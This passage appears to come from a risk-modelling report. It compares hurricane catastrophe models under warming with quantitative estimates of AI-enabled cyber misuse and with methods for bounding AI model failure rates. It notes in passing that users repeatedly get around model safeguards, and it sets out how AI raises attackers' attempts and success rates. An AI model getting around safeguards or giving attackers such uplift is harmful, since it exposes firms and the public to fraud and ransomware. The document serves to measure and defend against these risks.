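4. A second ratio, drawn from past storms in the same region, converts the peak wind speed to the speed at landfall. The ratio is zero for storms that never reach land.

For example, a storm might form where the potential intensity is 80 metres per second. If the simulation drew a ratio of 0.75 for peak wind to potential intensity and 0.8 for landfall wind to peak wind, the storm's winds would peak at 60 metres per second and reach land at 48, just below the threshold of 50 for a major hurricane. If warming raised the potential intensity by 5%, a storm with the same ratios would reach land at 50.4 and count as major.

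Liu and colleagues checked the simulation against the number of landfalls each year from 1980 to 2025. For major hurricanes, its typical error was 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average every year. This modest gain is probably overstated because the ratios and the average come from the same years used in the check.

At 1.2°C of warming, storms up to Category 3 made landfall 13–15% more often than under the 1980–2025 climate, and Category 5 storms did so 22% more often. Liu and colleagues applied these changes to an existing event set while holding exposure and the damage function fixed. The average annual loss rose by 15% at 1.2°C and by 44% at 2°C. An insurer relying on the average climate since 1980 would therefore underestimate current losses by roughly 15%.

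### Why estimates of warming's effect disagree

Liu and colleagues applied the warming to one part of the simulation at a time to see where the 44% came from. Changing only the genesis index, and so the number of storms, raised the average annual loss by 40%, while changing only the potential intensity raised it by 3%. Multiplying the two effects gives the 44% increase (1.40 × 1.03 ≈ 1.44).

Other methods often give much smaller increases. When Liu and colleagues applied landfall rates from a widely used review of climate projections (Knutson and colleagues, 2020) to the same event set, the average annual loss rose by 10% at 2°C. With rates from STORM, an academic hurricane model, it rose by 17%. Most projections in the review assume that the number of storms stays the same or falls slightly.

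The 44% estimate is one of several that project higher losses. *Insured U.S. Hurricane Loss Under a 2°C Warmer Climate* (Pope and Phibbs, 2025) estimates that losses rise by 39% between 1.1°C and 2°C of warming. Verisk estimates that average US hurricane losses will be more than 20% higher in 2050 than in 2021 if countries cut emissions sharply, and more than 40% higher if they do not.

In *Augmenting Catastrophe Models to Quantify Financial Losses Under Prescribed Climate Scenarios*, Latchman, Clarke and Zapatka found that losses were more sensitive to the severity of major hurricanes than to their frequency. They increased each variable by an amount that a regulator had prescribed, so their ranking reflects those amounts and not how much each variable would change with warming. It therefore does not necessarily contradict the results of Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also underestimate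 the effect of intensity, because their final step changes how many storms fall in each category but cannot make a Category 5 storm stronger.

The number of storms is hard to project because methods that give similar results for the past can give different results for the future. Fosu, Sobel and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Future Tropical Cyclone Risk Using Downscaled CMIP6 Projections*, generated storms from 12 climate models using two versions of a genesis index. One version measured moisture by relative humidity, the water vapour in the air as a share of the most it can hold. The other used the saturation deficit, the difference between those two amounts. Both versions produced similar trends for the historical period, but for 2030 to 2050 the relative humidity version projected 14–17% more Atlantic storms and the saturation deficit version projected 8–14% fewer.

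An example shows why the two indices diverge. Suppose a body of air can hold 20 grams of water vapour and contains 14, so its relative humidity is 70% and its deficit is 6 grams. After warming, it can hold 24 grams and contains 16.8. The relative humidity is still 70%, but the deficit has grown to 7.2 grams, so the air counts as drier and less favourable for storms only under the second index.

The loss estimates split in the same way, and none of the projected increases was much above 10%. Fosu and colleagues suggest using the results as bounds on the change in risk. That is reasonable for their method, but Liu and colleagues' 44% is well above those bounds, so an insurer should not treat 10% as a maximum.

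In support of their projection, Liu and colleagues point out that Atlantic storms have become more frequent and that climate models fail to reproduce a recent La Niña-like pattern in Pacific temperatures, which may lead those models to underestimate Atlantic activity. But they also acknowledge that falling air pollution and natural variation may have caused part of the increase since 1980. By fitting straight lines, they attribute the whole trend to global warming. If cleaner air caused much of it, the trend may not continue to 2°C, in which case 44% is too high.

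Estimates of future losses can depend heavily on the choice of hazard model. In *Navigating and attributing uncertainty in future tropical cyclone risk estimates*, Meiler, Kropf and colleagues (2025) ran four hazard models through the same damage calculation for the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific. The largest increase in average yearly damage from climate change by mid-century was 20% with one model and no more than 5% with the others. An analyst who used only one model and reported its range would have missed most of the uncertainty.

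### Resampling and the largest losses

Generating a full set of storms and calculating the damage from each is slow, and insurers usually buy event sets that they cannot rebuild. They often resample instead, repeating or removing existing events until the set matches the new rates. Liu and colleagues used resampling to turn their landfall rates into losses.

Pope and Phibbs, who worked for the insurer MS Amlin, describe the procedure for an event set of 100,000 simulated years. They divided the US coast into 12 regions and assigned each storm to the region where it made its strongest landfall. If a region had 5,000 Category 4 landfalls and needed 25% more to represent the warmer climate, they chose 1,250 of the existing ones at random and copied them into random years. The average annual loss rose by 39%, but the 200-year total loss rose by only 26%.

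The main defect of resampling is that it cannot produce a single-event loss larger than those already in the event set. Event C in the three-event table occurs about 100 times in 10,000 simulated years, so doubling its rate means adding about 100 copies. This raises the average annual loss from $1.7 million to $2.7 million, but the largest possible loss from a single event is still $100 million. If warming also made winds 5% stronger, event C would cost about $121 million, assuming that losses respond to wind as steeply as in Clark's estimate (11% more loss for 2.75% more wind).

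To measure the error, Liu and colleagues compared resampling with a full simulation of storms in a warmer climate. Both used STORM's landfall rates, the same property and the same damage function. Resampling raised the average annual loss by 17%, while the full simulation raised it by 11.4%. The two gave similar increases for losses with return periods of 10 to 50 years. Resampling gave larger losses at shorter return periods and smaller losses at longer ones.

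Shifts in where storms made landfall are probably part of the explanation. In the full simulation, major hurricanes hit Florida more often, while weaker storms shifted towards coasts with less property. The average Category 5 landfall cost $83 billion, compared with $76 billion in the resampled set, and the average Category 2 landfall cost $23 billion instead of $25 billion. The resampled set, made of random copies of old storms, missed both changes. Resampling each region separately, as Pope and Phibbs did, can capture shifts in location, but it cannot produce a storm stronger than any in the original set.

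Petrie, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing climate change impacts in hurricane catastrophe models*, ran a second test for the insurer Inigo. They used two event sets from the same hurricane model, one for the climate of 2004–2023 and one for 2°C of warming, so they knew the result a good adjustment should reproduce. Resampling again fell short for the rarest losses. Their alternative keeps every hurricane but raises the wind speeds of all except the very strongest. If there are 1,100 hurricanes at 2°C for every 1,000 today, the method ignores the weakest 100 of the 1,100 and matches the rest by rank, so the 200th-strongest hurricane today gets the wind speed of the 200th-strongest at 2°C. This came closer to the target, raising the average annual loss by nearly 45%, compared with about 35% for resampling.

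Their test favours the alternative, because losses depended only on wind speed and the adjustment used the same formula to calculate them. In practice, an insurer would have to estimate how each storm's loss responds to stronger winds, whereas resampling keeps the losses already in the event set. Resampling overestimated the average in Liu and colleagues' comparison but underestimated it here. An insurer can reasonably use resampling for losses with return periods of 10 to 50 years when the change in climate is small, but should not rely on it to decide how much capital to hold against a 200-year loss.

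### What conditioning needs

To condition a simulation on the climate, the modeller first needs a driver that they can measure and match to events. Global warming is easy to measure, but many event sets do not record the climate in each simulated year. Pope and Phibbs could not tell which of their simulated years were La Niña years, so they placed the extra storms at random, which they say underestimates the rarest losses. Similarly, Stephenson and colleagues could not estimate b₁ from data on the driver, so they chose values that produced a given amount of clustering.

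The modeller also needs to know the mechanism, because a correlation may come from something else that changed at the same time. El Niño is a relatively easy case because the Pacific has warmed and cooled many times, so researchers can check repeatedly whether hurricane damage changes too. Global temperature has mostly risen since 1980, and researchers cannot easily separate its effect from that of cleaner air using the record alone.

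Finally, the relation must hold outside the observed range. The two humidity measures show that a good fit to the past does not guarantee this. Nobody can observe the storms of a warmer climate, so *Testing the performance of tropical cyclone genesis indices in future climates* compares the indices with storms in detailed simulations of that climate. This comparison can reveal that an index fails, but a pass is only as reliable as the simulation. Petrie and colleagues describe the validity of the newer climate-conditioned event sets as "largely untested".

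The risk of error grows with distance from the record. Suppose an event's rate rose from 1.5 to 1.8 a year as the driver increased by one unit. Two curves fit this equally well: a straight line that adds 0.3 for each unit, and an exponential that multiplies the rate by 1.2. They give 2.1 and 2.16 after one more unit, but 4.5 and 9.3 at ten units from the starting point. The choice of curve therefore matters little for another half a degree of warming, but a great deal for a driver that moves far beyond its past range, as AI capability may.

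## Estimating AI misuse from measured capability

An analyst can also condition a simulation on AI capability instead of warming, to estimate the losses from misuse at a given level of capability. Capability can be measured and has a plausible link to harm, so it meets some of the requirements for conditioning. But AI analysts have no record like the 73 years of hurricane damage that Pielke and Landsea sorted by the state of the Pacific, so they have to ask experts how harm would change with capability.

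SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published one of the most detailed attempts to estimate AI misuse from measured capability in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

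### Attempts, success and harm

The expected yearly harm from one type of attack is

E[H] = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a successful attempt. In an event set, N × P would be the event's yearly rate and h would be its loss.

AI can raise the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. A hypothetical attack with 1,000 attempts a year, a 2% chance of success and $500,000 of harm per success has an expected harm of $10 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the chance of success to 3%, the expected harm rises to $22.5 million, an uplift of $12.5 million. Either change alone would add $5 million. The other $2.5 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often, and an analyst who estimates the two effects separately and adds them will miss it.

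Most attacks succeed only if the attacker completes several steps, so P is a product of probabilities. With five required steps that each have a 0.5 chance of success, P is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If AI raises each chance to 0.6, P is 7.8%, about 2.5 times as high. Errors compound in the same way. If AI had no effect but an expert estimated that it added 0.1 to the chance of success at each step, the estimate of P would be about 2.5 times the true value.

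At some steps, an attacker has more than one option. If two independent ways into a network have probabilities p and q of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Probabilities of 30% and 40% give 58%. Raising the 30% to 40% increases the total only to 64%, because the other way in would often have worked anyway. The uplift therefore depends on where in the chain AI helps as well as on how much.

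### SaferAI's six steps

The method begins by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, target and attack. There are hundreds of possible combinations. Murray and colleagues reduced these to nine, ranging from amateurs who redirect invoice payments to state agencies that steal defence secrets. They favoured attacks that had been common and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This selection makes the nine unrepresentative, so the share of them that shows uplift can't be used to estimate the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

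Next, the analyst divides each scenario into risk factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. Murray and colleagues split the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics.

The third step is to estimate the yearly harm without AI, as a baseline. For ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals steal and lock a company's data and demand payment, Murray and colleagues assumed 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year. They assumed that 6.4% of attempts succeed and that each success causes about $0.8 million in harm, mostly the cost of recovery. This gives $102 million in harm a year. As a check, they scaled the groups' income up to the whole ransomware business and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close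 to the $813 million in ransoms that a blockchain analysis firm counted for 2024. However, the underlying figures are unstable. One survey found that the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million in a single year.

An outside specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and large errors. It also covered only baseline probabilities, for which some data exist, and not estimates of uplift.

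In the fourth step, the analyst chooses capability indicators. An indicator should be relevant to the risk, accepted by other researchers, and hard enough that even the best AI models score well below the maximum. Murray and colleagues chose two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither tests the ability to deceive a victim or negotiate a ransom, so for those parts of an attack the experts had to infer AI's skill from its success at technical tasks.

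The fifth step connects the scores to the risk factors. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them and then revise them. For each factor, the experts considered five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated the factor assuming that attackers had full use of an AI model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. Each estimate included a best guess, a plausible range, and the expert's confidence that the range contained the true value. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert made 50 such estimates per round for a single scenario.

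The human experts therefore covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different professional backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Using the same expert throughout a run is sensible because an expert who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect it to raise attackers' success rate. Mixing experts within a run would lose this correlation and make the range of results too narrow.

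The results describe uncertainty about average yearly harm, not variation from one year to the next. If the 95th percentile is $1 billion, the experts' estimates imply a 5% chance that the average exceeds $1 billion. A $1 billion loss with a 20-year return period would instead have a 5% chance of being exceeded in any one year. To estimate losses of that kind, an insurer would need a second simulation inside each run to draw the number of successful attacks in a year and a separate loss for each attack. Murray and colleagues list a two-level simulation as a possible extension. They also warn that their method probably underestimates risks in which a few enormous losses make up much of the average, and advise modelling those risks separately.

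### How much uplift the experts expected

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI. At that point, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, and the best AI system on BountyBench solved 12.5% of its tasks. Expected harm increased most for fraud by amateurs, because the simulated experts thought AI already helped with researching victims and writing convincing emails. No single risk factor explained the increase across scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure to limit it.

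Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues also attribute the fall to how the simulated experts gave their ranges. Some baseline ranges extended far upwards, which raised their averages. The simulated experts often replaced these with narrower, more symmetric ranges, so the average could fall even if the best guess stayed the same. Part of the fall in these two scenarios is therefore an artefact, and the same problem may have reduced the estimated uplift in some of the other seven.

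The simulated experts' most detailed estimates are for ransomware attacks on small firms. The table compares the baseline with the AI of October 2025 and with an AI model that can solve every task in both benchmarks. The fourth row is the product of every factor's most likely value, which is how SaferAI calculated its $102 million baseline.

| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
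|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success, from the most likely value of each step | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Yearly harm, from the most likely value of every factor | $102m | about $260m | about $590m |
| Most likely yearly harm in the simulation | not given | $103m | $196m |
| Range from the 5th to the 95th percentile | not given | $9m to $1.7bn | $30m to $2.9bn |

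Multiplying the most likely values suggests that AI had already raised the harm 2.5 times, but the simulation's most likely result, $103 million, is almost the same as the baseline. The two calculations differ because many of the ranges extend further below the most likely value than above it. The most likely chance of getting into the network, for example, was 66%, but the range ran from 18% to 93%, so a typical draw is lower than 66%. Multiplying several such draws produces a much smaller result than multiplying the most likely values.

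An insurer needs the average harm for pricing, and neither figure is the average. A lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed losses, would have an average of about $450 million if its 5th and 95th percentiles matched those for the AI of October 2025. Much of that average would come from the small chance of very large harm. The 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th, so the simulation leaves the size of the harm very uncertain. The comparison between the two levels of AI is more stable, since the harm roughly doubles whether the analyst compares the simulated results or the products.

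In the same scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were in some cases more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The two groups largely agreed on probabilities, differing by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If two of the factors multiplied together are each 70% lower, the total is about one-eleventh as large, which is enough to explain the gap.

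Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. A few very high estimates largely determined the human experts' average, which lay above the 75th percentile of their distribution. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability, and another's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline. The simulated experts made errors too, sometimes expecting less uplift from an AI model that could solve harder tasks. If they underestimated quantities in the other eight scenarios as much as they may have here, the uplift estimates for those scenarios are also too low.

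### An estimate for cybercrime worldwide

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to estimate the harm from a single AI model across all cybercrime. Its baseline for harm without AI is $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The baseline comes from earlier research that combined victim surveys with spending on security. By comparison, victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024.

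They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. The most common type is stealing login details, with 80 million attempts a year. Of these, 10% succeed, and each success causes $10,000 of harm, for a total of $80 billion. They then suppose that anyone can use an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a public service. In their calculation, this adds 20% more attempts to steal login details, and 12% of the added attempts succeed. The extra harm is 80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. Across all ten types, the extra harm is $67.9 billion, about 14% of the baseline.

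This calculation applies the higher success rate only to the added attempts. Existing criminals can use the same AI model, and if they also succeeded 12% of the time, the extra harm from stolen logins would be $35.2 billion. Making the same change for every type of attack in which AI improves the success rate raises the total to about $164 billion, which is 2.4 times the published figure, with no change in the AI model's capability.

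Measured capability has little effect on the total. The capability indicator is how often an AI model completes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in six attempts out of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. Anterola and colleagues use these results only for attacks on large companies. The total is $67.9 billion with six completions, $55.9 billion with two, and $49.9 billion with none. Most of the estimate comes from fraud and common malware, for which they assumed the uplift instead of deriving it from a score.

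The part that depends on capability is also uncertain. Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the chance of completing such an attack by multiplying the probabilities of each step in SaferAI's ransomware scenario, and got 8.4% instead of 60%. They call the sevenfold difference an open question. Some difference is expected because SaferAI's probabilities describe criminals who attack small firms without using AI. But if 8.4% were right, the extra harm from attacks on large companies would be about $2.5 billion, not $18 billion.

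Anterola and colleagues multiply the extra harm by a factor for the AI model's release conditions, which determine who can use it. The factor is 1 for public access.

| Who can use the AI model | Factor | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, who can also download and modify it | 2 | $135.8bn |
| Anyone, through a public service | 1 | $67.9bn |
| Anyone, through a service with stronger safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3bn |
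| Customers whom the developer has vetted | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32bn |
| The developer's own staff | about 0 | less than $0.01bn |

Where a row has a range, the factor depends on the attacker. For example, vetting should exclude nearly all amateurs, but a state agency can set up a convincing front company.

The release conditions change the estimate far more than the AI model's score does. Restricting access to vetted customers cuts the estimated harm by a factor of about 200, while going from no completions to six changes it by a factor of 1.4. But Anterola and colleagues chose the release factors without measurements, and describe them as targets for auditors to check. To keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service gives them. An insurer assessing a developer should therefore ask how often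 false identities pass the developer's checks and how often users get around its filters.

### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues also applied the formula to biological weapons and concluded that there is too little evidence for an estimate. Cybercrime has some data for all three terms, but for sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era, the number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed the chance of completing every stage, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can still give probabilities, but there is no record of outcomes to check them against.

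Evidence about uplift is also weak. A controlled exercise by RAND compared teams that had AI and the internet with teams that had only the internet. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were, but the AI models it used are now old. In Anthropic's trials, people scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols with one AI model and 1.97 times as high with a later one. Anthropic judged the next AI model slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so these differences may be due to chance.

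A high score on a knowledge test is not enough to estimate the overall chance of success, which is the product of the chances of completing each stage. If AI raises the chance of completing a planning stage from 50% to 100%, it doubles the overall chance. But if a later stage that requires practical skill has a 1% chance, the overall chance cannot exceed 1%. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, on which AI models already score very highly. Anterola and colleagues found no widely accepted indicator that covers every stage and on which models could still score much higher. They also warn that laboratory automation may be weakening the practical barriers, so the chance of completing the later stages may not stay low.

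Leaving the number out was right. An estimate built from three guessed terms would look like the cyber estimate, so a reader could easily give the two equal weight. The analysis is still useful because it shows that evidence is missing on how AI affects the stages that now stop most people.

### When the scores stop rising

Cybench shows how quickly a benchmark can stop being a useful indicator. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in SaferAI's analysis of October 2025. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues reported a top score of about 93% and rejected the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores can hardly rise any further. SaferAI's experts had considered AI models up to the level of Cybench's hardest tasks, and within nine months of that analysis AI models had covered most of the range that remained above 55%.

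An estimate tied to a saturated indicator stops rising even if the danger continues to grow. In Anterola and colleagues' calculation, an AI model that completed the simulated attack ten times out of ten would cause $79.9 billion of extra harm. Any more capable model would get the same figure. A harder test solves this only after experts have estimated how its scores relate to harm, and SaferAI's elicitation takes weeks or months for one scenario.

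The score also depends on how much computing power the tester allows. In the simulated network, increasing the computing budget tenfold improved AI models' progress by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker who can afford more computing power than the tester may therefore have a more capable tool than the one the tester measured. Analysts should record the computing budget with every score and compare only scores obtained with the same budget.

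Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger for stronger safeguards that does not use the dollar estimates. The trigger is met when the lower confidence bound on an AI model's rate of completing the simulated attack is above zero. They intend this rule to prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, but with the type of interval they specify, a single success always puts the lower bound above zero. Requiring the lower bound to exceed a small positive rate, such as 5%, would fix this.

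Hurricane modellers also have to extrapolate, but from a relation they have observed over part of the range. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect scores to harm, so SaferAI's experts had no measured relation to start from, even for existing AI models. They argue that controlled trials, which compare attackers with and without AI, can test only existing AI models, whereas experts can consider future ones. That helps with planning, but it does not make the experts' answers accurate. Trials of current AI models could at least show whether the lower part of the relation is right.

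In the online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter doubted that benchmark scores reveal much about the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview. One of the risk models' developers replied that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation, and that some experts had considered their assigned task irrelevant to the step they had to estimate. The team is adding other evidence, including tests on simulated networks. Using several indicators should make the estimates less dependent on one saturated benchmark, but the experts will have to judge how to combine them.

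### When people adapt

Even an accurate estimate of how capability relates to harm can become outdated, because attackers, defenders and AI developers respond to one another. Terrorism risk models have a similar problem.

Attackers may use AI to pursue more valuable targets instead of making more attempts on the old ones. Murray and colleagues looked for this shift by pairing scenarios with small and large targets. They found no clear sign of it for ransomware and mixed results for attacks on infrastructure. They treated the number of attackers in each scenario separately, so their results cannot show groups moving from one scenario to another. If six of ten groups abandon small firms for large ones, an analyst who updates only the large-firm scenario will count those six groups twice, and one who looks only at small firms will conclude that the risk has fallen.

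Defenders can use AI too. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that firms must also weigh their models' benefits for defenders. SaferAI's risk models leave these benefits out. Murray and colleagues argue that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, and say their method could include defences later. The assumption that attackers adopt AI faster is reasonable for the first months after a model's release, when many organisations have yet to change their systems. It is weaker over longer periods, especially for flaws that a software company can fix for all its customers at once.

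Anterola and colleagues test the effect of defensive AI by reducing the harm that AI adds through common attacks. If defenders prevent half of it, the total added harm falls from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If they prevent all of it, about $18 billion remains, from attacks that require more skill. But the test applies better defence only to the harm that AI adds. Better defence would also prevent some of the $500 billion in harm that occurs without AI, and a 14% reduction in that baseline would offset the full $67.9 billion. The estimate therefore shows how much AI might help attackers, but not whether total cybercrime losses will rise or fall.

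Developers' safeguards can change how much misuse occurs at a given benchmark score. SaferAI assumes that attackers have full use of an AI model's capabilities, because users have repeatedly found ways around the safeguards of even the leading models. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor, once safeguards improve, for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. It would be better to include the factor now, with a value close to 1 if the evidence supports it, so that readers can see the assumption and change it. Analysts should also track the best AI model that anyone can download. Its developer cannot withdraw copies people already have, so its capabilities are the minimum available to attackers.

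SaferAI does not recommend using its exact figures for decisions. Murray and colleagues say the results are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which attacks to defend against first, and that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. The claim about disagreement is well supported, since they traced a tenfold disagreement about total harm to the estimates of quantities. The comparisons are reliable only if the errors are similar across scenarios. If every estimate is three times too high, the ranking stays correct. But defenders can stop fraudulent emails more easily than they can replace a power company's control systems, so leaving out defence probably exaggerates the harm in some scenarios more than in others.

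### Comparing estimates with observed harm

Murray and colleagues say that if a risk model built with their method predicts ten times as much damage as without AI, and consistent yearly figures show no change, that would be significant evidence that the model is wrong. The test is fair for a prediction that large, but most of the estimates here are harder to check. An extra $67.9 billion is small compared with the uncertainty in a baseline that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so only a series that measured losses the same way every year could reveal it.

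Counting attacks of one type would be a better test. The most likely values in SaferAI's ransomware scenario imply about 130 successful attacks a year without AI and 280 with the AI of October 2025. If the attacks were independent and someone could count them all, less than three weeks of data would be enough to detect that change, according to the power calculation used earlier for hurricanes. The data would be hard to get because many victims keep attacks secret and few reports identify the type of group responsible.

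Insurance claims capture only a small part of the harm. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) cites an estimate that insurance covers about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, with small and medium-sized firms the most underinsured. Claims are therefore least informative about these firms, which are the ones in SaferAI's most carefully studied scenario. Insured firms may also have better security than uninsured firms, in which case their losses would understate the general trend.

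The insurer Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) says that the frequency of cyber incidents stabilised in several markets in 2025, which it attributes to AI-driven detection and better resilience. In the United States, the average cost of a data breach reached a record of more than $10.2 million. These figures are hard to interpret because stable frequency could mean that AI gave attackers little help, or that it helped attackers and defenders about equally. They also describe 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, so they cannot be used to test an estimate for a model of that capability.

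Even a clear rise in attacks would not prove that AI caused it, because many other things, including ransom payments and police action, are changing at the same time as AI capability. SaferAI's team therefore hopes to record predictions before controlled trials begin. If a risk model implied that an AI model would raise the success rate at one step from 50% to 60%, researchers could give the AI model to half of a group of testers and compare the results. They would need about 390 attempts in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or about 40 in each half for a rise from 50% to 80%. Such trials can test the effect of AI on individual steps, but not how many criminals will use it or how often they will attack. The human and simulated experts disagreed far more about quantities of this kind than about probabilities.

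## Estimating failure rates for an AI model with no record

Failures are easier to measure than misuse, because a developer can run a new AI model thousands of times before release and count its errors. But on the day of release, the only other evidence of its failure rate is the record of the model it replaces.

### What a clean test result allows

Suppose a new AI model completes 30,000 test tasks without a serious failure. If every task has the same chance p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^30,000. This drops to 5% when p is about 1 in 10,000, so the analyst can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than that. A shortcut for finding this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of tasks, because e^(−3) is about 5%.

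A rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 100,000 failures in a billion uses. The developer would need 30 million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to 100 failures in a billion uses.

Even the weaker bound holds only if the trials are independent and the testers notice every failure. If the 30,000 trials are 300 tasks run 100 times each, and failure depends mostly on the task, they provide evidence closer to that of 300 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. If the trials are independent but the testers miss half of all failures, the bound doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. The bound also applies only to the kinds of task tested.

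### Borrowing from the predecessor

Suppose the previous AI model failed twice in a million runs. An analyst can count that record at a discount by multiplying both its failures and its runs by a weight w between 0 and 1. The calculation also needs a starting belief about the rate. A common choice is a Gamma distribution that acts like an earlier record of half a failure in no runs, which keeps the estimate above zero. If the predecessor had F failures in N runs and the new AI model has f failures in n runs, the estimated rate is

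(0.5 + wF + f) / (wN + n)

The new AI model has no failures in 30,000 runs, so the results depend heavily on w.

| Weight on the old record | Calculation | Estimated failures per million | 95% upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 / 1,030,000 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 5% | 0.6 / 80,000 | 7.5 | 27 |
| 0% | 0.5 / 30,000 | 17 | 64 |

The estimates range from 2,400 to 17,000 failures in a billion uses. At zero weight, the estimate comes entirely from the half failure assumed at the start. Assuming one failure instead would double it, from about 17 to 33 per million uses.

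Choosing the weight means judging how much has changed, a problem that developers of self-driving cars also face. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. At 2 million miles a week, that would take more than two years, and the software would change many times in that period. If every update restarts the count, no version will ever have enough miles, but if no update does, a company can use miles driven by old software as evidence that its new software is safe.

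There are reasons to count the miles a self-driving car drove before a software update: most updates change little, and the record also reflects things that stay the same, such as the sensors and the company's testing. But a small change can introduce a serious fault. Runs from an earlier AI model should count for less than a car's old miles, because training a new model can change behaviour on every task at once.

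Analysts can get some idea of the right weight from how much failure rates changed between earlier releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with OpenAI's AI models. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. If such changes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its variance s² is about 0.46. A record with k failures is then worth roughly

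1 / (1/k + s²)

failures for predicting the next AI model. Two failures are worth about one, which is a weight of about 50%. Two hundred failures are worth only about two, a weight of 1%. However long the predecessor's record is, uncertainty about what changed limits its value to about two failures. This limit applies to ordinary misbehaviour in closely related AI models, and a bigger change would lower it.

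### Assuming the worst that the evidence permits

Software reliability researchers including Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed a more cautious approach, conservative Bayesian inference. The analyst states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every starting distribution consistent with those beliefs, updates each one with the test results and reports the worst answer. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) credits Strigini and Povyakalo with using this method to find the lowest chance that a system that has succeeded n times will succeed in all of its next m runs.

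Suppose an analyst is 50% sure that a new AI model is free of a certain fault, and has no opinion about how often the fault would cause failures if it were there. After 30,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 30,000 are also clean is at least 83%. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in 34,000 runs, which is rare enough to escape the test but common enough to cause a failure soon afterwards. The minimum falls to 60% for the next 300,000 runs, and for a billion runs it is barely above the starting 50%. A clean test therefore provides strong evidence about a period of use as long as the test, but almost none about a period thousands of times longer. This is a good reason to release an AI model in stages, so that each stage adds to the record before the next one begins.

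*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that the most pessimistic starting distribution depends on what the analyst has observed and what they want to claim.

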